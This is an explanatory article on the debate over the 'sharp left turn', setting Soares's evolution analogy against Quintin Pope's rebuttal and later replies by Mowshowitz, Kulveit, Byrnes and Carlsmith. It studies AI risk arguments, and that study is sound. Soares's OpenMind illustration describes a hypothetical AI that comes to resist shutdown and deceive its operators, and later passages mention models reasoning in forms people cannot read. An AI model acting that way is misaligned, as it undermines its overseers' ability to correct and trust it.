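# Does the sharp left turn survive without the evolution analogy? Quintin Pope and his critics

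## Soares's prediction and Pope's objection

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system becomes able to do many things it never trained for and, at the same time, the training that had made it behave as its developers wanted stops working. LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn*, a reference entry on the forum where much of this debate took place, defines it similarly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, set out the idea in June 2022, relying on a comparison with human evolution. In April 2023 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, argued that evolution provides no evidence for it. The question since then has been how much of the prediction still holds if Pope is right.

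Soares thinks there is a very large chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities like a human's, will kill everyone. Pope puts the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1%, according to *The conscience of AI*, a 2024 profile from Oregon State University.

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent. They measure the network's error, change its parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeat this a great many times. Generalization is how well what the network learned carries over to situations unlike those in training, and a distribution shift is the change from the training situations to the new ones. Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers intend. An AI can keep its skill through a distribution shift but lose its alignment, and then it competently does something its developers don't want. Soares predicts this outcome.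 "Fast takeoff" is a weaker idea, that capabilities will rise rapidly, whatever happens to alignment, so a person can expect a fast takeoff and still reject the sharp left turn.

### Two claims

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far beyond its training and masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. The team would probably not have trained it for its most impressive feats. He compares this to humans reaching the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. He also guesses that "in the same stroke" the system's alignment will turn out to have been shallow, and its good behaviour will not extend to the new domains.

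Soares illustrates this with an invented company called OpenMind, which trains its AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs readily pursue objectives described in plain English. OpenMind trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly undisturbed. They also learn to answer moral questions as well as any other kind. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that lesson carries over well, but the system now wants to avoid being switched off and will deceive its operators where that helps. Soares explains that many kinds of training push a system towards the same sound ways of thinking, while nothing comparable pushes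 its goals towards the ones its developers had in mind.

OpenMind's good results before the turn would look the same whether or not a turn was coming. Soares acknowledges this and says he does not find it convenient. He expects AIs to do better and better on alignment tests, and the scores to create a false sense of security. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that watching AI pass certain thresholds of ability without incident perhaps could too, though he cannot say in advance which thresholds. Good behavior from present-day systems is therefore weak evidence to him, for or against a turn. His prediction has to rest on general reasoning about minds and on history, so it matters a lot whether the historical example is a good one.

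Soares thinks the turn could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be more capable and uses the added capability to redesign itself again, but it doesn't have to. He notes that humans surpass the other animals even though they neither understand nor control their own minds well enough to do this. He has in mind "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

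### Evolution as the example

Evolution does two separate jobs in Soares's post.

One use of the evolution analogy is to make a sharp gain in ability believable. Some people tell Soares that progress will be gradual, so before any small team has an AI able to kill everyone, a larger body such as a state will have a slightly weaker one and use it to keep order. Soares answers that the only real case we have of intelligence developing was not gradual. Natural selection worked on animals continuously, and then humans broke sharply from earlier trends in what animals could do. With their machines, they far exceed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight.

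Soares also lists the usual rejoinders but declines to argue with any of them. Perhaps natural selection was a poor optimizer, or humans were not so far above the trend. Or perhaps culture made all the difference, and nothing that arises inside an existing culture can repeat what humans did. Pope's argument is close to the last of these, but he also proposes a mechanism.

Soares also uses the analogy to show alignment failing. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Ancestral apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, since they could not reason about fitness. Modern humans can, but this has changed very little about what they want. They invented condoms, and they will fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food. Soares points out that clever people are eager to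 make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace the pleasure of a meal with a calculation about reproduction.

Soares calls the example of apes and humans his "central analogy", but he says that he is summarizing his position rather than arguing for it. He also grants that human developers, who can foresee the trouble and adjust their training, have a better chance than natural selection did.

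### Pope on why humans took off

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) accepts that humans went through a sharp left turn but disputes its cause. The essay drew wide notice after it won a $50,000 first prize, one of two, in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving. The funder wanted arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and it received 135 entries. Schukraft warned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, so the prize shows little more than that they thought the essay worth answering.

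Pope describes evolution as two learning processes, one inside the other. The outer optimizer is natural selection, which adjusts genes once a generation. Genes specify the brain's learning rules, which are the inner optimizer and run throughout an animal's life. The people he is answering expect gradient descent to act like evolution and produce something inside the AI that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent could add them, just as human civilization advanced much faster than human genes changed.

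In an ordinary animal species, the members of each generation perform many billions of learning steps between them over their lives. On Pope's account, everything they learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits a slightly altered mix of genes and starts learning again from nothing, so learning doesn't accumulate across generations, though it may be fast and powerful within a lifetime.

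One step in this cycle changed when older humans began passing a fraction of their knowledge to the younger generation through culture, so death now destroys only part of what people have learned. Pope compares this to distillation in machine learning, where developers train one model on the outputs of another. In his analogy, each human generation gives the next better training data than it had itself.

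The effect was dramatic, he argues, because brains learn so much faster than species evolve. He supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, which he regards as conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so a single brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. Now suppose that only 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture:

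1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

Culture then keeps about 120,000 updates' worth of learning per generation, compared with one for evolution. Pope rounds this, saying culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The inputs are guesses. The calculation also counts one update to a brain as equal to one update to a gene pool, though Pope suspects the brain update is worth more. His conclusion would still hold if the inputs were far off, because the share of learning passed on to the next generation would have to fall to around one part in a billion before culture became as slow as evolution. The calculation shows how large the effect would be if humans went from passing on almost nothing to passing on a little, but it cannot show that this happened or that this was the change that set humans apart.

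If Pope's account is right, though, human evolution doesn't give Soares the precedent he needs, a sudden gain in generality without new training data to match. Pope argues that the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly as they grew larger and more efficient, that this made little difference for a long time, and that no slight improvement suddenly made them broadly capable. Progress jumped when culture began to preserve the huge amount of learning that had previously been lost with each generation. Pope also attributes the breadth of human ability to culture, because people accumulated knowledge in more and more fields over many generations.

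### No such reserve in AI training

AI could repeat the human turn by the same mechanism only if developers were discarding learning on a comparable scale and someone could suddenly start to keep it. Pope thinks developers are not discarding that much. They train one large model, which is the best way known to turn a given amount of computing power into ability, rather than dividing that power among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs and then deleting them all. They do use small models to tune the process, but these take little computing power. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much as the final training run.

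Pope himself raises the obvious reply that developers train each new model from scratch, so the computing power that went into the old ones is wasted. He answers that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the last. If every model takes ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, then all the earlier models together took only about a ninth of what the newest one takes. Recovering all of it would be a modest gain, far smaller than the factor of a billion that he finds in the human case.

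Researchers have also tried building AI with an outer process that shapes an inner one, and the results do not suggest that giving the inner process far more computation helps. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process than on the outer one. Later work removed almost all of the inner process's computation and got about the same performance.

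He concludes that a developer who wanted to bring about a sharp left turn for evolution's reasons would have to do all of the following:

1. deliberately build an inner optimizer whose own objective makes no mention of human values;
2. give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has;
3. let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from outside.

Each condition describes something about evolution. The brain's learning rules respond to rewards and prediction errors, not to inclusive genetic fitness. The billion is the ratio of brain updates to genetic updates. Natural selection does not intervene during an animal's life when it is learning the wrong things. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a 2025 LessWrong post, uses the word "slack" for the room an inner learner has before the outer process corrects it, and by this measure evolution left an extraordinary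 amount. Pope thinks no sane developer would copy this arrangement, which he likens to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. He thinks it would be a bad plan even for someone who cared only about capabilities.

Much of Pope's argument describes how companies trained models in 2023. It is good evidence about those systems, but it needs checking again whenever training methods change. The argument also covers only one mechanism, and Pope accepts that AI could still advance very fast by other routes, through AIs that do AI research or gather their own training data.

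Steven Byrnes summarizes Pope's reasoning in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a long review of the dispute. In his summary, humans pass far more knowledge to one another than other animals do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are on the human side of that divide, so they already have whatever humans gained by crossing it.

### Two training runs

None of this addresses the examples of condoms and good food, because wasted learning has no bearing on what a creature wants. Pope had discussed goals the year before, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). He argued there that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through the brain's learning process and reward circuitry. A person's values then grow out of those and the life the person leads. Gradient descent has no such intermediary, because it directly adjusts the network whose behaviour the developers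 care about.

The 2022 post also argues that evolution could not have made humans value inclusive genetic fitness. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so nobody valued it more than anyone else did. Selection can only act on differences between individuals, so it had no means of favouring people who cared about fitness as such. This is a real disanalogy with any AI whose training gives it a concept of what its developers want, though an AI could have that concept without wanting the same thing.

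The 2023 essay also argues that humans are a poor example of the usual worry about distribution shift, which is that a system trained in one environment will behave differently when developers use it in another. Humans look like an example because evolution trained them in the ancestral environment and they now live in a world with contraceptives, but Pope points out that no individual human went through that sequence. A brain keeps learning throughout life. Someone alive today began with an untrained brain and learned in the modern world, while an ancestor 50,000 years ago began with another untrained brain, of much the same design, and learned in a different environment. In machine learning terms, these are separate training runs on different data. The difference in the resulting behaviour tells us little about what one trained system will do when its circumstances change.

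This objection weakens the human case as an example of distribution shift, if the trained system is the individual brain and not the lineage. It does not change the fact that selection favoured genetic fitness for an immense length of time and produced creatures that mostly do not care about it. Pope calls this an easily predicted result when an outer process shapes the learner but does not control what it learns, and he holds that AI training does not work that way. In 2022 he still gave evolution about 4% of the weight in judging how an AI's values will relate to its training objective, compared with about 60% for the way individual humans learn, but by April 2023 he gave evolution no weight.

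## What is lost if evolution is no evidence

One reply to Pope is that he refuted an argument Soares never made. Pope treats the sharp left turn as a product of gradient descent, but a LessWrong commenter pointed out that Soares's post doesn't mention gradient descent. On the commenter's reading, the thesis is about what happens once an AI reaches roughly human ability, however it gets there. The commenter expects a break at that point, regardless of how much optimization came before, because such an AI can reflect, deceive people and have ideas nobody has had before.

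The commenter's example was Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that calls a language model repeatedly to work through a long task. Volunteers were improving it by rewriting the code around the model, without retraining the model, and a later version might do some of that rewriting itself.

Pope answered that his whole post is about gains from sources other than gradient descent. If Auto-GPT learned to improve its own code, gradient descent would have created its ability to program, and that ability would then lead to further abilities without gradient descent. He said this would not lead to a sharp left turn, then qualified the claim to say that human evolution, at least, gives no reason to think it would. He attributes the human turn to a roughly billionfold increase in usable optimization power, and he sees nothing like that in Auto-GPT's development.

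Pope also doesn't believe that human-level ability is a special threshold. He wrote elsewhere that AGI is just shorthand for what developers get when they fit a flexible enough model to data covering a wide enough range of useful behaviour, and that nothing "wakes up" in it. The commenter thinks something important changes at that level, and knowing what caused the human turn can't settle which of them is right.

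Soares's text gives some support to both. The case of apes and humans is his "central analogy", so Pope is criticising a comparison that Soares does rely on. Soares also gives a reason that does not mention evolution: training favours sound thinking, but not the developers' goals. He uses the first half of that reason to explain evolution, writing that sound thinking has such a strong pull that natural selection "managed to stumble into general intelligence" without any foresight. Humans are his one observed instance of this general tendency. If Pope is right, Soares can still make the argument, but without an observed instance to support it.

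### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope writes that if we understand what caused the human sharp left turn, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. This is a stronger claim than that the analogy is weak.

He explains this with an imaginary car maker called EVO-Inc., run by "insane space clowns" who fit its cars with landmines for hubcaps, so the cars keep blowing up. Another manufacturer might study EVO-Inc.'s crash data, conclude that flying fragments are a serious danger in a collision, and put armour between the driver and the wheels. The armour would not stop its own cars' fuel tanks from catching fire. Both companies' cars explode, but Pope thinks the second company has nothing to learn from the first.

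Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) is the most detailed reply to this part of Pope's essay. Mowshowitz would learn a good deal from EVO-Inc, because discovering that a dominant car company used landmines as hubcaps would make him trust companies less to notice obvious dangers. He also thinks Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent, since the mechanism behind a precedent rarely carries over exactly.

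Pope replied that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other. For example, the pattern of dust on his pillow gives him no information about North Korea's nuclear weapons. He added that natural selection is not an organization, so its results are not evidence of how organizations fail. Mowshowitz granted the point about the dust but did not accept that evolution and AI development are nearly that unrelated.

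In the story, Pope stipulates that the two companies' problems have different causes. He and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the same is true of evolution and AI training, so the story makes Pope's position clear without adding support for it.

They also disagreed about Pope's three conditions for repeating the human turn. Mowshowitz asked why it should matter whether anyone meant to build the inner optimizer, and why it would need to be a billion times stronger than the outer one rather than just strong enough. He also thought an outer process could supervise an inner one and still fail to control it. Natural selection, for instance, never stopped acting on culture. Celibate religious communities stayed small because they had no children, but selection still failed to align culture with reproduction, and it has done worse as cultures have changed faster. Pope replied that he had listed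 the conditions for a turn with the same causes as the human one, and had not claimed that misalignment requires all three.

### How much the human turn can tell us

Mowshowitz's main argument is a thought experiment in which humans never had a sharp left turn. In this imagined history, civilization took millions of years of steady gains to reach its present state, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. Mowshowitz thinks it would be crazy for someone in that world to have the same expectations about AI as we do, so our actual history must be some evidence about AI.

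Pope called that world close to impossible. It would contradict nearly all his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities, and his expectations about AI would then depend on what he replaced those models with.

Pope explained his view in terms of probability in a long comment under Mowshowitz's post. The hypothesis is that sharp left turns have general causes, which would operate in both evolution and AI training. As Pope reads Soares, a sharp left turn in humans was almost certain if such causes exist and almost impossible if they don't, which would make it excellent evidence for them. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because culture began to preserve so much learning. If it was equally likely with or without general causes, the fact that it happened is not evidence for or against them.

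Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. We start with even odds that general causes exist and assume that, if they do, a human turn was certain. How much the human turn raises those odds then depends on how likely it was without general causes.

| Chance of a human turn without general causes | Calculation | Probability of general causes after seeing the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) | 91% |
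| 0.7 | 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.35) | 59% |
| 1 | 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) | 50% |

The middle row shows how Mowshowitz could be right about his imaginary world and still get little evidence from the real one. With those numbers, a history without a human turn would lower the probability of general causes from 50% to zero. Seeing the turn raises it by only nine points, because a turn was already 85% likely. So the human turn is some evidence unless it was bound to happen anyway, but it may be very weak evidence, and we can't work out how weak from the thought experiment.

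The last row is Pope's view, and it leaves the probability at 50%. Removing a piece of evidence returns a hypothesis to its earlier probability without refuting it. Someone who accepts Pope's view should therefore keep whatever probability they gave general causes for other reasons, whether that was 50% or 2%.

Pope evidently considers a sharp left turn unlikely if evolution is no evidence for it. He asks why anyone should then even consider the "very specific claim" that an AI's generality will surge at the same moment as its alignment fails. A commenter answered that an AI's actions depend on what it believes and which actions are open to it, and that a surge in generality changes both, so it is a natural time to worry about alignment. This is a reason to consider the claim, but it doesn't show how likely the claim is.

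Pope accepts that evolution and AI training have some causes in common but denies that these causes have the same effects in both. For example, a stronger optimizer, run for longer, makes more progress. In human history this predicts the sudden jump that came with culture, while for AI it predicts that models will keep improving as developers use more computing power, which is already the trend.

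His other example is the hypothesis that agents trained by reward just do what they were trained to do, "without any weirdness". Pope thinks this is false, but closer to the truth than most people on LessWrong think. The hypothesis is fairly reassuring about AI, but it also predicts that people today will behave very differently from their ancestors, who learned in a different environment, so that difference is no evidence against it. Mowshowitz also more or less accepts the hypothesis, but it doesn't reassure him. He thinks a capable agent that gains new powers will naturally use them in new ways, and that people do this all the time.

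### Whether anyone knows why humans took off

Pope's whole calculation depends on his explanation of the human sharp left turn, which Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, called something between "speculative" and "wrong".

Pope had written that in other species everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Kulveit objected that many animals pass on some of what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and parents change the surroundings their offspring grow up in, as beavers do with dams. He also pointed to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in some regions of the monkey brain, and he took them as a sign that monkeys can learn a great deal by watching. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, and animals already had the means to do it, he found it odd that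 no species had gained such a huge benefit before humans did. Pope's account would seem to imply that every species that teaches its young should have developed a civilization.

Pope replied that these other channels are saturated, meaning that they give each generation the same fixed head start over what its genes alone would provide. Human culture can pass on more each time, so the gains accumulate. Pope also said that wasted learning was only one necessary condition for the human turn. Others probably mattered too, such as paying close attention to other members of the species and not living entirely in water.

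This answers the simplest version of the objection, because a species can teach its young for a million years without accumulating anything. It doesn't explain why only humans got past the limit. Kulveit doubted that the channels were full. He thought it more likely that animals could have passed on more but would have gained too little for it to be worthwhile. He also complained that Pope's account was becoming vaguer, because letting any unused resource take the place of the wasted learning makes the account more likely to be true but less informative about AI.

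Several other things could have set humans apart. Kulveit mentions fire, symbolic language, and an arms race in which people needed ever larger brains to understand and manipulate one another. Another possibility is that cultural practices began to spread from person to person faster than they died out. A small change could have been enough, much as a virus causes an epidemic once each case leads to slightly more than one new case.

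Present-day humans may not help much in choosing between these explanations. A commenter defended Pope by citing Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to the commenter, the book reports that four-year-old children do no better than chimpanzees of the same age on a wide range of tests, except where they can succeed by imitation. Kulveit answered that human genes have been adapting to culture for roughly ten thousand generations, so a talent for imitation could be a result of the human turn rather than its cause. Similarly, Chihuahuas are much friendlier than wolves, but that friendliness is a result of domestication and doesn't explain how the breed began.

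If Kulveit is right about how little we know, Pope can't be nearly certain that humans would have had a turn without general causes. Someone might give Pope's explanation an even chance, and think a turn without general causes was 40% likely if that explanation is wrong. They should then put the overall chance of a turn without general causes at 0.7, as in the middle row of the table, and the human turn moves them from 50% to 59%.

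Kulveit wrote that the failure of Pope's argument would not make evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn, and he shares Pope's scepticism about other attempts to draw strong conclusions from human evolution. But he thinks that if something like the start of culture could happen among AIs, that would favour a sudden change over a gradual one.

Mowshowitz also conceded that if the human turn was bound to happen, there is no reason to cite it as evidence, and people should discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable and what those imply for AI. But he wasn't convinced that it was quite so inevitable. He said evolution comes up because the mechanisms aren't obvious to most people, and without the example the argument would look like a giant leap. That is a fair defence of using evolution to explain the idea, but an example can make an idea easier to grasp without making it more probable.

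### Evolution in the 2025 book

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, kept the analogy. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", which uses evolution as a cautionary tale, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The question is whether selecting for AIs that act friendly will produce AIs that are friendly. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats the comparison with natural selection as the book's primary argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed.

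*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page in MIRI's online supplement to the book, is more careful about the comparison. It says that gradient descent and natural selection are alike in that both blindly adjust something internal until the outward behaviour is right. But it also discusses their differences, which it suggests might explain why the AIs of about 2024 seemed shallower than people.

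Some writers would rather repair the analogy. The selective-breeding post replaces natural selection with a breeder who chooses which animals reproduce to get particular traits. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes offers his own improved evolution analogy and finds in it reasons for both reassurance and concern. Pope says people who hear his argument often try to "rescue" evolution like this, for instance by comparing it to the programmers instead of to gradient descent. He thinks that comparison also fails, because programmers choose a training method for reasons that have no counterpart in evolution.

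The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the book's central argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, shortly before he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He calls natural selection one of Yudkowsky and Soares's "favorite reference points" and a "flawed analogy for AI training". He expects them to argue that AIs will have many different drives, some of them long-term, because humans do, but he thinks this relies far too heavily on the comparison. Developers can select more intensely and intelligently than nature did, and can deliberately search for motives they don't want. Carlsmith suggests that testing early humans this way would have shown quite clearly, long before anyone invented condoms, that they did not value reproductive fitness for its own sake, though he notes that such tests would have worked only on people who weren't trying to deceive the tester.

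Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange and alien motives. He also finds a worry in the book that doesn't depend on evolution, namely that any limited set of training examples is consistent with many rules for behaving in new situations, and developers can't be sure which one the AI has learned. His reply concerns how well machine learning systems handle unfamiliar inputs in practice.

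## Whether AI abilities could still jump

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes two ways a fast takeoff could happen without repeating the human case. In the first, AIs do AI research and find better training methods, which produce better AIs. Pope expects progress to speed up sharply at about the point where AIs contribute more to this research than people do. In the second, AIs seek out training data that will make them more capable. For example, an AI working on its bioengineering skills might repeatedly collect and analyse biological data, far faster than human scientists could.

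Pope expects a smaller jump from either route than culture gave humans, because neither would suddenly start a learning process many thousands of times faster than the one before. He also expects the jump to be narrower, because he credits the breadth of human ability to culture and so thinks an AI should need new data for each new field. It can refine the data it already has, but only up to a point, just as scientific theory can advance only so far without experiments.

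Soares predicts a large gain in ability across many fields in a short time. Progress can be fast without being that sudden or general. Abilities that double every few months for years are growing fast, but not suddenly. They can also jump in one field and barely improve in others.

A jump much smaller than the human one could still be enormous, since Pope puts that one at a factor of about 100,000. One commenter asked why he was so sure an AI jump would be smaller, when an AI might be able to rewrite its own code or choose what to learn. Pope's own comparison gives the question some support, because he points out that humans have never been able to redesign their brains and so never had the feedback loop that AIs doing AI research would have. Mowshowitz thought AIs doing AI research and AIs choosing new training data both closely resembled people teaching other people. Pope rated the resemblance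 low for the research and moderate for the training data.

Another commenter suggested that AI might still get its own boost from human culture. Once an AI understood science well enough to tell good sources from bad ones, everything it had read on the internet would become more useful to it. That gain would be sudden and general. Someone replied that developers would probably use earlier AIs to filter the training data first, so the gain would come in smaller steps.

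### AlphaZero and the locked building

In a 2023 reply to Pope, Byrnes proposed a third route, autonomous learning, in which a system makes lasting improvements by producing and judging its own work, without new training data from outside. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, worked this way and reached superhuman strength within days. People can also learn this way. Byrnes wrote that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics.

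The language models of 2023 could not do this in any lasting way. Byrnes expected someone to get it to work eventually. Because it would be an advance in learning itself, he saw no reason for the gains to stay in one field, and he doubted they would come gradually.

A commenter answered that autonomous learning was nothing special. It would bring a fast takeoff only if the algorithms suddenly improved a lot, and the commenter saw no reason to expect bigger leaps here than elsewhere in AI. The commenter said developers could already get language models to teach themselves to prove theorems, though more slowly than people learn. Developers had put little public effort into this because collecting more text was easier.

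Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine spending a week trying to think of a good AI experiment, either by reading randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word or by following whatever looked promising and rereading the confusing parts. The commenter would obviously choose the second. The commenter agreed that an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, with a far larger memory and a far longer life, would take off extremely fast, but expected developers to approach that efficiency in steps.

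Pope's answer was that autonomous learning needs a gap between producing good work and recognizing it. He spelled out the procedure in a comment under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*:

1. Train a model on some data, so that its outputs have roughly the same range of quality as the data.
2. Take many outputs and score them with a classifier. This can be another model, a person, or a program that runs the output and checks the result.
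3. Keep the outputs that score well and train a new model on them.
4. Repeat with the new model.

The gains continue as long as a higher score means better work. Pope thinks that in most fields higher scores eventually stop meaning better work, and the process stops helping.

This can work even with an imperfect classifier. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good, and the classifier labels nine ideas in ten correctly. Out of 1,000 ideas, it will pass 9 of the 10 good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so about one in twelve of the ideas it passes is good. If the next model produces good ideas at that rate, a second round raises the share to 45%, and a third to 88%. But this assumes that the classifier's mistakes are random. If it passes the same kinds of bad idea every time, each new model will produce more of them, and the scores will keep rising after the ideas have stopped improving. Mowshowitz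 similarly worried that each model would inherit the classifier's flaws and amplify them.

Chess doesn't have this problem because the rules always settle who won. A program might still look good by beating a weak opponent, so developers test each version against many others, mostly its own past versions. Formal proof is similar, since a computer can check every step. Military strategy has no such test, and neither do most scientific theories or engineering designs. Pope says the world would look extremely different if we could easily tell which of two strategies was better.

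### Judgment that improves with use

Byrnes returned to this in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, where he agreed that the gap matters but thought Pope underrated human judgment. People built modern mathematics without proof-checking software, because mathematicians can tell whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. They get better at this as they work, without an outside source of correct answers. Byrnes calls this ability discernment, and people also have it in law, business and philosophy.

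Pope had already allowed for some of this. In his procedure the classifier can be a version of the model, so each improved model can supply an improved classifier. Both accept that judgment can improve along with the work it judges. Byrnes thinks this can continue indefinitely in almost any field, while Pope thinks that in most fields the judgments will drift away from what is actually good.

Byrnes divides open-ended progress into three parts: generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them so that new ideas build on old ones. Natural selection and science have all three. He says Pope's argument about culture deals only with the first. In early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models had very little of the other two. A person who realizes a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and a scientific community can remove a mistake from its textbooks. A chatbot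 could correct itself within a conversation, but the correction did not change what the model knew afterwards.

He expects an AI with all three to go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge. A commenter cited Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for a model's initial training rises as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. On that estimate, even a 10% improvement takes nearly seven times as much computing, which suggests gradual progress. Byrnes replied that he was talking about something else. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and nobody gave them better training data. He also distinguishes this from AIs doing the work of today's AI researchers, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer descendants.

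Pope's bioengineering example assumes that progress depends on gathering new data. Byrnes thinks it is "complete nonsense" to measure an AI's progress by counting its experiments. Someone has to decide which experiment is worth doing and what the result means, and some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. The data often already exist in published papers, but nobody has analysed them well, which he says happens all the time in his own neuroscience research.

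This is a good objection to a strict limit of one new dataset per field. But Byrnes also imagines a cynic who says the fields where people rely on discernment alone, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made the least progress in fifty years. He calls this too strong but concedes "a kernel of truth". If human discernment often goes wrong without outside evidence, an AI's could too, and the errors might take longer to notice if the AI produced ideas faster than anyone could test them.

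Byrnes writes that the shift to AIs with all three parts might come in a single training run with a better method, but he would bet on something more gradual, perhaps over a couple of years.

### How big a jump, and from what

Byrnes also argued that the world as a whole could meet Pope's three conditions for repeating the human turn, even if no single developer did. Many companies train models on objectives that don't include human values, and some leave a training run alone until it finishes. The outer process is the competition between these companies, in which successful methods attract imitators and funding. This competition is billions of times weaker than the training itself.

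Pope replied that he didn't expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than every earlier one. Byrnes called this something of a straw man. He argued that a training run could produce a qualitatively better model because of a better algorithm, autonomous learning, or "grokking", in which a network that has memorized its examples abruptly learns the general rule behind them. He thought all of these were much more plausible than a leap in computing power.

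Pope then agreed that jumps from such sources were more likely. So he showed only that a jump like the human one requires a huge leap in computing power, not that every jump does.

A later commenter asked whether AI development had moved towards evolution's two-level structure. Developers now train models to write out a long chain of thought, the working that leads to an answer, and reward them when the answer is right. The reasoning could be the fast inner process, and the training could be the slow outer one. The commenter thought that very long chains on hard problems came close to meeting Pope's conditions.

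A reader other than Pope gave two reasons to doubt it. Developers can train the model on the contents of its chain of thought as well as on its final answer, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal learned during its life. The model also starts each new chain with what it learned earlier, including what it knows about human values, while each animal starts from nothing. The reader expected that developers would eventually let models reason in a form people can't read, which would weaken only the first reason.

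Some learning is still wasted, because a model can work something out in one conversation and have no trace of it in the next. In 2023 Pope guessed that learning from a prompt and learning by gradient descent were about equally efficient, to within a factor of ten. Another commenter, summarizing Pope's argument, added that developers used far more computing power to train models than to run them, so saving everything models learned in use would not create a more powerful learner. Long chains of thought have since shifted the balance towards running models, but matching the human case would still require a very large imbalance.

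### Mathematics and other recent evidence

In early 2025, Byrnes wrote that no AI had yet autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. Developers were already building systems, such as AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover, in which an AI searches for plausible proofs and a proof checker such as Lean checks them. Byrnes wrote that such an AI can, in theory, keep getting better at proving things.

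Lean has the same role as the classifier in Pope's procedure, and its results stay accurate. But it only checks whether a proof is valid, not whether an idea is worth pursuing, so it doesn't replace the discernment that Byrnes has in mind. Byrnes suspected that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason in long chains of thought, had also learned from problems whose answers were already known. Such models got better at new problems in science and mathematics, but he had heard that they became slightly worse at poetry. If so, this kind of training can improve performance on new problems without improving it in every field.

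Gains in mathematics can look more sudden than they are. An AI that gets steadily better at a problem scores nothing until it solves it, and if many problems are about equally hard, it will solve them at about the same time. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 LessWrong post, raises a similar concern about work that is hard to check, where ability may build up unnoticed and then seem to appear suddenly. Its author has been building tests that measure partial progress.

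The nonprofit METR measures the speed of progress more directly. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in its original tests, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of four months for the original plot and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

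At the slower of these rates, the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, and at the faster one eightfold. METR had warned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the horizon lengths. Even a move from the slower rate to the faster one would be a modest acceleration compared with the change that Pope attributes to culture.

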